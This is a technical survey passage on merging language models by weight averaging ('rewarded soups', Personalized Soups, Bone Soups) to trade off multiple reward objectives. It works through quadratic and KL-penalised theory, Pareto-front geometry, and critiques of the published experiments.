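The prediction was too high in about a quarter to a third of cases and too low in the others. An even average of two experts lies about 0.7 times the length of one weight change from each expert, if the two changes are equally long and orthogonal. On problems like these, the quadratic model would then be good enough to tell a small loss from a large one, but not to rank two soups with close scores. The error could grow quite differently in a language model.

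The size of M in real networks matters just as much. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned independently on different data have very similar curvature in both attention and feed-forward layers. This favours averaging, because soups are optimal when curvatures are equal. But those models were trained on example answers rather than rewards, and curvatures with broadly similar structure could still have large ratios in some directions.

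Rame and colleagues expect M to grow as the rewards become more different, which would weaken their guarantee. Directly opposed rewards fall outside the analysis. If R₁ has a maximum, −R₁ has a minimum at the same point and no maximum, so there is no second expert to average with. The second model would drift indefinitely unless something else in the training, such as a KL penalty, stopped it.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

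A different line of analysis compares a soup with an ensemble, which runs both experts and averages their outputs. Let f(x, θ) be the output for input x, and let θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ be the soup. Expanding each expert's output around the soup gives

f(x, θ₁) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) + λ∇f · (θ₁ − θ₂)

f(x, θ₂) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) − (1 − λ)∇f · (θ₁ − θ₂).

Multiplying the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, then adding them, cancels the gradient terms. The soup's output therefore equals the ensemble's, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between the experts. Rame and colleagues adapted this result, their Lemma 4, from earlier work on averaging.

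The smallest network in which the error appears has two weights in a row and outputs d · h · z for input z. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026), on merging robot policies, uses the experts (d, h) = (1, 1) and (2, ½), which both output exactly z. Their average is (1.5, 0.75), which outputs 1.125z, an error of 12.5%. If each expert moves halfway towards the average, the error falls to a quarter of that. It disappears if the experts have the same d, because the output is then linear in the only weight that differs. The same problem can arise with LoRA, whose update is the product BA, if a developer averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately instead of averaging the products.

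Lemma 4 helps explain why averages of nearby experts don't collapse, but it is weaker evidence that they make good compromises. It applies equally to an ensemble that averages probabilities, which amounts to choosing an expert at random for each word. Choosing at random between whole answers only reaches the chord. In the quadratic model, the soup's advantage over the chord is λ(1 − λ)Δ, and Δ shrinks with the square of the distance between the experts, so the advantage is of the same order as the error from truncating the expansion. Determining whether a soup beats the chord therefore requires some information about the rewards.

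### The exact optimum under a KL penalty

Developers usually tune language models with a KL penalty, and for that case Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive the best compromise exactly. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives the whole response y to the prompt x. Let π_ref be the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises the expected reward Rᵢ minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref is

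πᵢ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(Rᵢ(y|x)/β) / Zᵢ(x),

where Zᵢ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. In other words, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Rearranging the formula recovers the reward from the finished expert:

Rᵢ(y|x) = β log(πᵢ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Zᵢ(x).

The best model for the mixed reward Σᵢ μᵢRᵢ has the same form as each expert. Replacing each Rᵢ by its expression above gives

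π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Πᵢ (πᵢ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^μᵢ = Πᵢ πᵢ(y|x)^μᵢ.

The starting model cancels because the μᵢ sum to 1. The result is a product of experts, a geometric mean of the experts' probabilities with the user's preference weights as exponents.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a full answer, an answer with safety advice, and a refusal. A helpful expert gives them probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and a harmless expert gives 1%, 39% and 60%. With equal preferences, the product of experts gives 14%, 72% and 14%, whereas choosing an expert by coin toss would give 30.5%, 39% and 30.5%. The product favours the response to which both experts give substantial probability, as a compromise should.

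The same result also follows from writing each penalised reward as −β times the KL divergence from π to πᵢ, plus a constant. The best compromise is therefore the model with the lowest μ-weighted divergence from the experts. An identity in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that this model is the experts' normalised geometric mean.

The second derivation also gives a reason to expect soups to do well in RLHF. The KL divergence between two similar models is approximately quadratic in the difference between their weights. Its curvature is the Fisher information matrix, which depends on the model and the prompts but not on the reward. If the experts share their prompts and their β, and stay close to the starting model, their penalised rewards have nearly the same curvature. M is then close to 1, soups are close to optimal, and λ = μ is close to the right choice.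 This argument applies only to penalised rewards and to experts that have nearly reached their optima. Most papers plot fronts for the raw rewards, which can have quite different curvatures.

A real soup only approximates the product of experts. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities. Averaging the logits gives the geometric mean of the next-token probabilities. Shi and colleagues point out that averaging weights is equivalent to averaging logits if the experts differ only in a final linear layer. If earlier layers differ too, the two are equivalent only to first order. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that averaging weights, unlike ensembling, leaves a model's expressive capacity unchanged. A single network may therefore be unable to represent the product.

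Working token by token introduces another error, because the optimum is a product over whole responses. Suppose both experts begin half of their responses with "Yes" and half with "No". After "Yes" they continue identically, but after "No" their responses have almost nothing in common. The exact product therefore puts nearly all its probability on responses that begin with "Yes". A token-level product still picks "No" half the time, because the experts' probabilities for the first word are the same. Shi and colleagues' method, which runs all the experts and combines their next-token probabilities, also has this weakness, which they acknowledge may degrade the results.

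Imperfect experts add to the error. If every response's log-probability under each expert is within 𝓛 of its ideal value, the product falls short of the best penalised reward by at most 2e^C · 𝓛, in units of β. Here C bounds the KL divergence between the starting model and the experts, both actual and ideal. The guarantee weakens exponentially as C grows, so it is useful only if training has changed the experts no more than moderately.

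### A proof that soups can miss the optimum

Shi and colleagues also prove that the second hypothesis can fail under the KL penalty and almost all the related penalties they consider. For the KL penalty, they construct an example with a small network, three possible responses and three rewards. Reward i gives 1 to response i and 0 to the other two. The starting model gives all three responses the same probability, and β is 1. The ideal expert for reward i has a logit of 1 for response i and 0 for the others.

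The network has three hidden units, and expert i uses only unit i. Its weights are 1 into that unit, 1 from that unit to response i, and 0 everywhere else. Averaging reduces both weights of 1 to λᵢ, so the logit for response i becomes λᵢ × λᵢ = λᵢ².

For a user with preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best model has logits of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for any number t, since adding a constant to all the logits does not change the probabilities. To match them, a soup's shares would have to be √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). These add up to at least 1.39, but a soup's shares must add up to 1, so no soup is optimal for this user.

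In this example, the soup is only modestly worse than the best model. With λ = μ, the soup gives the three responses probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, compared with 23%, 32% and 45% for the best model. It achieves 87% of the best model's improvement in penalised reward over the starting model.

The failure also comes from the experts' weights, not from the rewards. Suppose the starting network has a weight of 1 into each hidden unit and zeros in the second layer. Expert i can leave the first layer alone and set each of its three weights into response i to 1/3. Its logits are the same as before, so it is still the same ideal expert. But the average now has logits of λᵢ instead of λᵢ², and λ = μ gives exactly the best model for every user. Real fine-tuning would change both layers and end up somewhere between the two cases. Shi and colleagues specify the experts' weights in their proof and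 do not require that training from one shared start could reach them.

The same issue can arise in attention layers, which multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to determine which earlier tokens to draw on. Reversing the signs of both leaves their product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But averaging the reversed model with an unreversed one largely cancels out both the queries and the keys, much like the swapped neurons in the |x| example.

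Shi and colleagues tested this on two T5-large language models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. With the models as trained, soups performed about as well as the method that combines the experts' predictions. When they reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, soups performed noticeably worse than that method. The first result supports rewarded soups, because ordinary fine-tuning had not caused the problem. Nothing in the reward favours the reversed version, so training from a shared start is unlikely to produce it.

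The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all networks and all experts, but it gives no estimate of the loss for experts fine-tuned from one model. The earlier quadratic example is harder to dismiss because its experts are at the true maxima of simple rewards, and no other choice of weights for them would close the gap.

Shi and colleagues also show a limit on every method that combines finished experts, including their own. Suppose there are four possible responses. The first reward gives 1 to response A and −1 to B, and the second does the reverse. Of C and D, one earns ½ from both rewards and the other earns 0 from both. When the two rewards are weighted equally, the response that earns ½ is the best choice, since A and B average 0. But without a KL penalty, the first expert always answers A and the second always answers B, whether the best choice is C or D. The experts are the same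 in both cases, so no way of combining them can reliably find the best response.

A KL penalty prevents this, because each expert then multiplies the starting probability of every response by a factor that depends on the reward and is never zero. In theory, even a very weak penalty preserves the information, but the probabilities of the compromise responses become so low that small training errors can outweigh them. Long reinforcement learning with little or no penalty may therefore harm soups even when the line between the experts has no barrier.

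### Compromises that no weighted sum selects

Mixed-reward training, the usual baseline for soups, cannot reach every compromise either, however well it optimises. On a plot of two rewards, all models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on μ. Training pushes this line outwards until it touches the last achievable model. Changing μ tilts the line, which can select any point on a front that bulges outwards. If the front has a dent, however, the line touches the edges of the dent first, so no choice of μ selects a point inside it. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states that weighted sums find only the two ends of a front that curves inwards all the way.

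*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) uses a front of this kind for two costs, where lower is better:

c₂ = 1 − 0.5c₁ − 0.5c₁², for c₁ between 0 and 1.

Every point on the curve is Pareto-optimal. At c₁ = 0.5 the second cost is 0.625, so the equally weighted cost is 0.5625. At both ends, (0, 1) and (1, 0), it is 0.5. With unequal weights, the weighted cost at one end falls below 0.5. Whatever the weights, at least one end has a lower weighted cost than every point between them.

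Other training objectives can reach points in a dent in the Pareto front. One is to optimise the first reward while requiring a minimum score on the second. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) applies this method to structural design, where fronts can have dents. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends Tchebycheff scalarization, partly because it covers all the Pareto-optimal policies. This method minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score.

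Soups can reach a dent as well. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) uses two losses,

f₁ = 1 − exp(−‖θ − a‖²) and f₂ = 1 − exp(−‖θ + a‖²),

where a is a vector of length 1. In 100 runs with different weightings, weighted-sum training found only the extreme solutions. The experts here are a and −a. Each loss depends only on the distance to its own expert, so the Pareto-optimal models are exactly the points on the line between them. Averaging the two experts gives the entire front.

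In this example, the second hypothesis holds perfectly, but the first fails because both losses are 0.63 at the midpoint, while the chord is at 0.49. A barrier on the line therefore does not prove that better compromises exist elsewhere in the space of weights.

The midpoint is still a poor choice for a user whose preferences are a weighted sum, because either expert alone has a lower mean loss. Choosing between the experts by coin toss also gives an expected loss of 0.49 on each task, which is lower than the midpoint's. Random choice is a general way to fill in a dent in the front. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), the solutions that weighted sums can find are sufficient if users' preferences are linear or if policies may act at random. For one class of decision problems, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov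 Decision Processes* (2026) describes the front as lying on the boundary of a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, whose corners are policies that involve no chance.

Language models already sample their responses at random, but a single network of fixed size cannot necessarily reproduce a random choice between two others, so its front may curve inward in places. A developer could run both experts and pick one at random for each prompt, but each answer would then come from one extreme or the other. A user who wants every answer to be both reasonably helpful and reasonably careful might therefore prefer a soup, even one that scores below the chord.

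## The first experiments: averaging against training on mixed rewards

To test the second hypothesis, Rame and colleagues compared their soups with models trained on mixed rewards. They kept each task's usual network, algorithm and settings, and changed only the reward between runs. They scored the experts, the soups and the mixed-reward models on test data, using the same rewards as in training. They trained mixed-reward models at many values of μ on some tasks, but to save computing time they trained only one on others, with the rewards weighted equally.

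The table lists the comparisons whose outcome they describe. The numbers are hypervolumes, and here lower is better.

| Task | Rewards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | completeness, faithfulness | mixed-reward training better (0.340 against 0.367) |
| Reddit summaries | completeness, faithfulness | averaging slightly better (1.176 against 1.186) |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | tie (0.140 each) |
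| Image captions | BLEU4, ROUGE | averaging better |
| Image captions | BLEU1, METEOR | mixed-reward training better |
| Image generation | two aesthetic scores | averaging better |
| Image generation | two aesthetic scores and a safety score | mixed-reward training better |
| Locating objects in images | accuracy on small, medium and large objects | roughly a tie, at the starting model's level |
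| Humanoid running | speed, speed with a penalty on large movements | mixed-reward training slightly better |

### Summaries and answers from LLaMA-7b

For the language tasks, Rame and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7b with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Training lasted one or two passes through the data, and the answers were 16 to 32 tokens long. Current assistants are much larger and write much longer answers.

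The two summarisation tasks are the only language tasks on which they compared whole fronts. The area above the soups' front was 8% larger than for mixed-reward training on news and 1% smaller on Reddit, although these percentages depend on where the ideal point is placed. Both tasks used the same two reward models, so the choice of rewards cannot explain why the order reversed. The texts differed, and the news models trained for two passes instead of one. The reversal could also be due to chance, since each hypervolume is a single figure without a margin of error.

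The other language tasks were answering technical questions from Stack Exchange, writing movie reviews and acting as a general assistant. The baseline for these tasks was one model trained on an equal mixture of the two rewards, and the soups' front passed through that model's scores. On every language task, the soups scored above the chord.

These three tasks are an easier test than they appear. Most of the reward models came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and they all score whether an answer is adequate to the question, though they differ in architecture and training. Averaging two experts trained for nearly the same goal is closer to making an ordinary model soup than to finding a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. Rame and colleagues did not train one expert for each of those goals, although the assistant's prompts came from a dataset about both. The same reservation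 applies to their test with four rewards, in which they trained an assistant expert on each of four such reward models and averaged the experts equally. They took the result as confirmation that soups can handle more than two rewards.

Scoring models with their own training rewards has another drawback. If a model learns to exploit a flaw in a reward model, its score rises, so the method that exploits the flaw more thoroughly will look better. Rame and colleagues did check that averaging doesn't garble the text. They measured how predictable the summaries were to other language models, and the averaged models' values lay between those of the two experts. They also tried evaluation rewards that weren't used in training, which a later section covers.

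### Captions scored by five metrics

The captioning experiments used ExpansionNetv2, then the best network for captioning COCO, a standard photograph collection. Its developers had already tuned it on CIDEr, a metric that gives more weight to distinctive words. Rame and colleagues then trained separate copies of it on BLEU1, which counts single words shared with the reference captions, BLEU4, which counts shared runs of four words, ROUGE, and METEOR, which also accepts synonyms. Training on BLEU1 alone lowered ROUGE somewhat, because BLEU falls when a caption includes words that are not in the references, while ROUGE falls when it leaves out words that are.

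The BLEU1 and ROUGE soups tied with mixed-reward training at 0.140. This is the clearest result in favor of averaging, because it compares two whole fronts for rewards that conflict. Setting λ equal to the user's μ came close to the best possible choice here, as did picking λ on separate data. Running both experts and averaging their predictions scored higher than the soup but took twice as much compute to run.

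An equal average of five models, one for each metric, beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr. Four of the models were newly trained. The fifth, the CIDEr expert, was the starting model itself, because a second round of training on CIDEr had improved nothing. Rame and colleagues also added the models to the average one at a time, and each addition widened the range of metrics on which the soup did well.

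They repeated the BLEU1 and ROUGE training once each with a different random seed. The fronts moved somewhat, but the soups stayed above the chord. Two runs per reward are few, and the repeats test only the first hypothesis, not how far the tie with mixed-reward training would shift if all the runs were repeated.

### Generated images, boxes and a humanoid

The image generator was a diffusion model with 2.2 billion weights. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. One reward, called ava, came from a model trained on 250,000 images with human quality ratings. The other, cafe, came from a model trained on 3,500 real-life and manga-style images. The training was simpler than RLHF. The starting model generated 10,000 images. For each reward, Rame and colleagues kept the better-scoring half and fine-tuned about a tenth of the generator's weights on it, with more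 emphasis on the higher-scoring images.

The soups beat mixed-reward training. Those with a 10% or 20% share of the cafe expert also beat the ava expert on both rewards, including ava, the one it was trained on. The ava expert evidently had not maximized its own reward, although the quadratic analysis assumes that every expert does.

In the visual grounding task, a model reads a description and draws a box around the matching object. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Rame and colleagues trained one expert each for small, medium and large objects, and the small-object expert got worse at large ones. Mixed-reward training on all three sizes and an equal average of the three experts both did about as well as the starting model, so the soup was useful only to someone who wanted to favor one size over the others.

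In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, averaging the weights of a model fine-tuned for BLEU and one fine-tuned for METEOR again gave a range of compromises between the two metrics. Rame and colleagues report no hypervolume for this task. For the humanoid, a single training run with equally weighted rewards produced a policy slightly better than the soups.

### What a tie with mixed-reward training is worth

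The image generator's results limit what the other experiments can show about the second hypothesis. A soup beat mixed-reward training there, so mixed-reward training had not reached the Pareto front, and matching it elsewhere does not prove that a soup has reached the front. Rame and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say it is why they used "towards" Pareto-optimal alignment in their title.

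Weighted-sum training is also a basic way to train on several rewards. The updates from different rewards can conflict, or one reward can dominate because its scores vary more. Researchers have developed methods for handling such conflicts, mostly outside language modelling. Rame and colleagues tried one of these methods but could not get it to work, so they did not compare the soups with a stronger form of joint training.

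They suggest that averaging sometimes beats training on mixed rewards because it combines the experts' skills and also, like an ordinary model soup, reduces the effect of random variation between runs. In the captioning experiment with repeated seeds, they averaged the two BLEU1 models and the two ROUGE models separately, then interpolated between the two averages, and found that the two benefits could be combined.

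If this explanation is right, part of the soups' advantage comes from averaging two training runs, regardless of their rewards. Each mixed-reward model comes from only one run. A fairer comparison would average two mixed-reward models trained at the same μ with different seeds. That average would have the same smoothing as a soup of two experts, so any remaining difference would come from mixing weights rather than rewards.

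### Rewards that conflict

Rame and colleagues conclude from the captioning and image results that averaging does better relative to mixed-reward training when the rewards are more similar. For captions, they judged similarity by how well an expert trained on one metric scored on the others. BLEU4 is closer to ROUGE than BLEU1 is by this measure, and averaging tied with mixed-reward training when ROUGE was paired with BLEU1 but clearly beat it when ROUGE was paired with BLEU4. Training on METEOR lowered scores on the other metrics, and mixed-reward training did better than averaging when METEOR was paired with BLEU1.

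The image generator showed the same pattern. Rame and colleagues added a third reward, nsfw, from a detector that estimates how safe an image is by comparing it with a set of unsafe words. The detector flagged poor-quality images less often, so the generator could raise its safety score by making worse pictures, while the two aesthetic rewards encouraged better ones. With all three rewards, mixed-reward training scored higher than averaging.

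The conclusion agrees with the theory, in which conflicting rewards move the experts farther apart and make their curvatures less alike. But it is based on only a few cases, and the nsfw comparison both added a conflict and raised the number of rewards from two to three. In the two summarisation tasks, the order of the two methods reversed even though the rewards were the same. A better test would keep the number of rewards fixed, vary how strongly they conflict and repeat each run several times.

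*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) also warns that experts that differ a great deal can merge into a model that performs poorly on every objective. It adds that a model trained on mixed rewards, which specialises in none of them, may do well on some and badly on others.

If the pattern holds, it is a serious problem for rewarded soups, because people need a choice of compromises mainly when rewards conflict. When two rewards nearly agree, one model trained on either of them, or on their sum, would suit most users. As a remedy, Rame and colleagues propose training one model on all the rewards first and then starting the separate experts from it. This is less simple than the original recipe, but the experts share more of their training.

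### How many runs two experts replace

A slightly worse front may still be acceptable if it takes far fewer training runs. To measure this trade-off, Rame and colleagues imagined users whose preference weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They gave each user the best of 11 soups, with λ at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and calculated the average reward across users, using each user's own weights. They then did the same with the best of M mixed-reward models. M had to be much larger than 2 before the mixed-reward models matched the soups made from just two experts.

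The calculation is somewhat unfair to mixed-reward training. It averages over every possible selection of M models from 11 values of μ, and many of these selections leave large gaps. A developer who could train only three models would space them out. In the simplest quadratic case, with equal curvatures, three randomly selected runs fall short of the optimum by about 3.5 times as much on average as three runs at μ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The number of runs needed is therefore probably lower than the calculation implies. In the equal-curvature case it would still be more than two, because even well-spaced runs fall slightly short of the optimum for most users, while every user has some soup that is optimal.

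Whether a soup takes less training than mixed rewards depends on how many compromises a developer wants to offer. A mixed-reward run uses the same training procedure as a run on one reward, so the two methods can be compared by their number of runs. Mixed-reward training takes one run per compromise, while a soup takes one run per reward, however many compromises it offers. A developer who will release one model with one fixed compromise therefore needs fewer runs with mixed rewards. A soup needs fewer runs when there are more compromises than rewards, or when the right compromise is unknown before training and the developer would otherwise have to guess several times.

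Soups also have practical advantages. The experts can train on separate machines without exchanging data, and adding a reward requires one more expert instead of a new grid of runs. Choosing λ takes much less compute than training, though each candidate soup still has to answer validation prompts and a reward model has to score the answers. The language experiments alone took about 4,000 GPU-hours, which helps explain why so few full mixed-reward fronts are available for comparison.

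### Personalized Soups

Four months after the rewarded-soups paper, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tried averaging on preferences that users express in words. It defined three dimensions, each with two opposite preferences.

| Dimension | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | an elementary school student can easily understand the answer | only a PhD student in the field can understand it |
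| Informativeness | concise and to the point | very informative, with all the background |
| Style | friendly, witty and humorous | unfriendly |

A user takes one preference from each row, which gives eight possible combinations.

Jang and colleagues started from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. For 10,000 prompts, Tulu-30B wrote two answers to suit a given preference, and GPT-4, in place of human annotators, chose the one that fitted it better. Jang and colleagues added neutral answers and answers written for the opposite preference, and trained a reward model to rank them all. They then used PPO and LoRA to train six experts, one per preference. For each user, they average the weights of the three experts that match the user's choices.

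A soup only combines experts from different dimensions, so the concise expert and the informative expert are never averaged together. Jang and colleagues call the preferences conflicting, but the direct conflicts are within each dimension. Some preferences from different dimensions also conflict, such as wanting an answer that a child can follow but that leaves out no background. Still, this is a milder test than METEOR or the safety score.

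They compared the soups with five alternatives. For each of the user's three preferences, judges chose which of two answers to the same prompt fitted it better, and the answer chosen for more preferences won the comparison. The win rates leave out ties.

| Alternative | How it works | Soup's win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Soup's win rate, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B | ignores the user's preferences | 59.9% | 60.6% |
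| Ordinary RLHF | trains on one reward for general quality | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Prompting | states the preferences in Tulu-7B's prompt | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Multitask training | imitates the answers that GPT-4 preferred | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| Prompted-MORL | trains one model with PPO on all eight combinations, stated in the prompt | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The last row matters most, because Prompted-MORL is the only alternative that uses reinforcement learning on several preferences at once. GPT-4 slightly favored the soups, by 174 to 154. The 24 crowdworkers favored Prompted-MORL, which won 86 of their 240 comparisons, while the soups won 67 and 87 were ties. The crowdworkers are the more independent judges, since both methods had trained on GPT-4's choices. But the experiment is too small to tell which method is better. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at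 least as uneven as the crowdworkers' would happen about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4's would happen nearly 30% of the time.

Prompted-MORL also differs from the baseline that Rame and colleagues used. It is one model that serves all eight kinds of user, whereas they trained a separate model for each choice of μ. Personalized Soups didn't compare its soups with a separate run for each combination, which might have done better than Prompted-MORL. The paper is therefore independent evidence that averaged experts can follow several instructions about style and content together, but it doesn't replicate the earlier comparison.

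The other rows have problems too. The detailed counts of wins and losses don't match the human percentages for several pairs. For the soups against prompting, the counts give 55.1% instead of 62.5%. Jang and colleagues also chose which version of each trained model to keep by its average reward on the 50 prompts they later used for evaluation. This could have helped the soups against Tulu-7B and prompting, which involve no training and so no such choice.

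Following a user's preferences did not make the soups noticeably less helpful in general. When GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall, ignoring the personal preferences, the soups did about as well as Tulu-7B. Prompting did much worse, and ordinary RLHF did best, as expected, since it is trained for general helpfulness. Some of the published answers are still odd. Asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the soup for simple, short and friendly answers ended with "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!" All the published examples come from soups, so it is unclear whether the averaging or the small starting model caused such errors.

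Jang and colleagues then added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which doubled the number of combinations to 16. They retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16, while the soups needed only two new experts. The soups won 59.1% of the comparisons that were not ties. GPT-4 was the only judge this time, and in the first experiment it had disagreed with the crowdworkers about which of these two methods was better.

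The main argument for averaging here is that the number of experts grows much more slowly than the number of preference combinations. With ten dimensions of two preferences each, a developer would need 20 experts to cover 1,024 combinations. Prompted-MORL would train only one model, but that model would have to see every combination in training or generalise to the ones it had not seen. However, averaging ten experts equally would shrink each expert's change to the starting model to a tenth of its size. Jang and colleagues averaged three experts at a time, so their results give little indication of how many preferences a soup could combine before the effect of each became too weak to notice.

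## Experiments that change what is trained before averaging

In a rewarded soup, each expert is trained separately, without accounting for the later averaging. The quadratic analysis showed that when two experts sit at the extremes of a trade-off, the best compromise can lie well off the line between them. Several newer methods therefore change the training, either by moving the experts closer to the compromises that users want or by training them together.

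### Bone Soups: experts trained on skewed mixtures

Xie and colleagues train two models on mixtures of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, one weighted towards helpfulness and the other towards harmlessness. This moves the endpoints of the interpolation inwards compared with training each model on a single reward.

1. Choose a number β between 0.5 and 1, which will be the share of the dominant reward in every mixture.
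2. For each reward, form a mixture that gives it β and divides the other 1 − β equally among the remaining rewards. Fine-tune one copy of the starting model on each mixture, using PPO with a KL penalty. Xie and colleagues call the results backbone models.
3. For a user with preference weights μ, find the coefficients λ at which the λ-weighted average of the mixtures equals μ.
4. Average the backbone models with those coefficients.
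5. Push the averaged weights a little farther from the starting model, by 10% to 50% of the distance they have already moved. Validation data decide how far.

Step 3 is a small system of linear equations. With two rewards, let μ be the user's weight on the first. One backbone model trains on the mixture (β, 1 − β) and the other on (1 − β, β). If their shares are λ and 1 − λ, the average mixture gives the first reward a weight of λβ + (1 − λ)(1 − β). Setting this equal to μ gives

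λ = (μ + β − 1) / (2β − 1).

| User's weight on the first reward (μ) | λ when β = 0.6 | λ when β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.33 |

When λ is above 1, the other model's share is negative, so the developer subtracts part of it. The result lies outside the segment between the two models and is not an ordinary average. Of eleven users spaced evenly from μ = 0 to μ = 1, eight get a negative share at β = 0.6 and four do at β = 0.8. Xie and colleagues regard negative shares as an advantage because they produce models that ordinary averaging cannot.

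Their earlier quadratic example, in which the first reward, r₁, peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), shows the benefit of the method. At β = 0.6, the backbone models are at (1.8, −0.455) and (2.2, −0.714). Their midpoint, (2, −0.584), is very close to the best model for equal preferences, (2, −0.6). This is because each backbone model is already the best compromise for some user with nearly equal preferences, and the curve of best compromises is nearly straight over the short distance between them.

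The same example shows a drawback for users with one-sided preferences. For someone who cares only about r₁, the best model is the ordinary expert at (1, 1), with a loss of zero. Bone Soups has no such expert and must extrapolate to it.

| β | Mean loss at equal preferences | Loss for a user who cares only about r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rewarded soup with λ = μ) | 3.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.60 | 0.87 |
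| Best possible | 2.60 | 0 |

Choosing a better λ for the rewarded soup would lower the 3.50 only to 2.86, so in this example the skewed mixtures achieve a result that no reweighting of the original experts could.

The follow-up paper, *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), proves a theorem about two rewards that each fall off equally in every direction, but at different rates from each other. For such rewards, Bone Soups beats a rewarded soup for every user whose μ lies within a certain interval around 0.5. At β = 0.6 the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.86, and for any β it is at least 0.71 wide. The theorem is weaker support for Bone Soups than it looks, because it assumes that the rewarded soup uses λ = μ. With these rewards, for every user, some rewarded soup is optimal, so the theorem shows only that Bone Soups is less sensitive to a poor choice of coefficients.

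### How much the skewed mixtures gained

Xie and colleagues tested the method by training LoRA adapters in two small language models. T5-large wrote long answers to questions from supplied texts, and Llama-2 7B acted as an assistant and summarised Reddit posts. They chose β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training with each value for a fifth of the usual steps and comparing the hypervolumes. In the results below, higher is better.

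| Task | Rewards | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | factuality, relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Long answers | completeness, relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Long answers | factuality, completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Assistant | helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Assistant | helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Reddit summaries | faithfulness, summary quality | 0.61 | 1.12 |

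Bone Soups did better on every pair of rewards. The shortcut λ = μ can explain little of the difference, since it hardly affects a whole front. The advantage on long answers held across three random seeds, and GPT-4 also preferred the Bone Soup's answers for factuality and relevance. When Xie and colleagues used all three question-answering rewards at once, the Bone Soup dominated mixed-reward training, which in turn dominated the rewarded soup.

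The precise mixtures seem to matter little. Xie and colleagues tried eight other sets of mixtures, drawn at random but always with one reward weighted at 0.6 to 0.8. Every set beat the rewarded soup on all three pairs of question-answering rewards. The recommended procedure had the best average rank, 3.67 out of 12, but the best random set was close behind at 4.00.

Some of the gain may not come from averaging. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on factuality alone, it drifted quickly from the starting model and reached their limit on KL divergence, so training stopped early. Training on a mixture of rewards was steadier, and the resulting model scored higher on factuality even though factuality was only part of its reward. A model that had maximized its own reward could not score lower on it than another model, so the rewarded soup was averaging undertrained models. More careful single-reward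 training might have closed part of the gap.

The comparison is also complicated by two features that the original rewarded-soup recipe lacks. The Bone Soup has a final step that pushes it further from the starting model, which improved its front for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also allows negative coefficients, which lengthen its front at both ends. Both features would be easy to add to a rewarded soup, and a comparison that included them would show more clearly how much the training mixtures contribute.

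Solving for λ is essential to the method. When Xie and colleagues kept the backbone models but set λ = μ, the results were worse than the rewarded soup for the pair factuality and completeness, and only slightly better for the other two pairs. This is because, according to the formula, ordinary averages of the backbone models at β = 0.6 correspond to reward weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so a user who asks for a 90% weight on factuality gets a model suited to 58%.

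A Bone Soup needs as many full training runs as a rewarded soup, but every run has to score its answers with all the reward models. Testing three values of β adds up to 60% more training, which a developer can avoid by picking one value. Adding a reward later changes every mixture, so the developer has to retrain all the models, whereas a rewarded soup needs only one new expert.

### Steering the average while it writes

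*Merge and Guide* adds a second average, this time of value models. For each reward, Xie and colleagues train a value model, a network that takes an unfinished answer and predicts, for every possible next token, how well the completed answer will score. They average the value models' weights according to μ. When the Bone Soup model generates an answer, they multiply its probability for each possible next token by exp(γ × predicted score), where γ sets the strength of the guidance, and choose the token with the highest product.

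| Method | Helpfulness, humour | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Faithfulness, summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-reward training | 8.39 | 5.84 | 2.03 |
| Rewarded soup | 8.54 | 6.05 | 2.05 |
| Bone Soup | 9.46 | 6.87 | 2.56 |
| Bone Soup with averaged value models | 10.09 | 7.04 | 2.50 |
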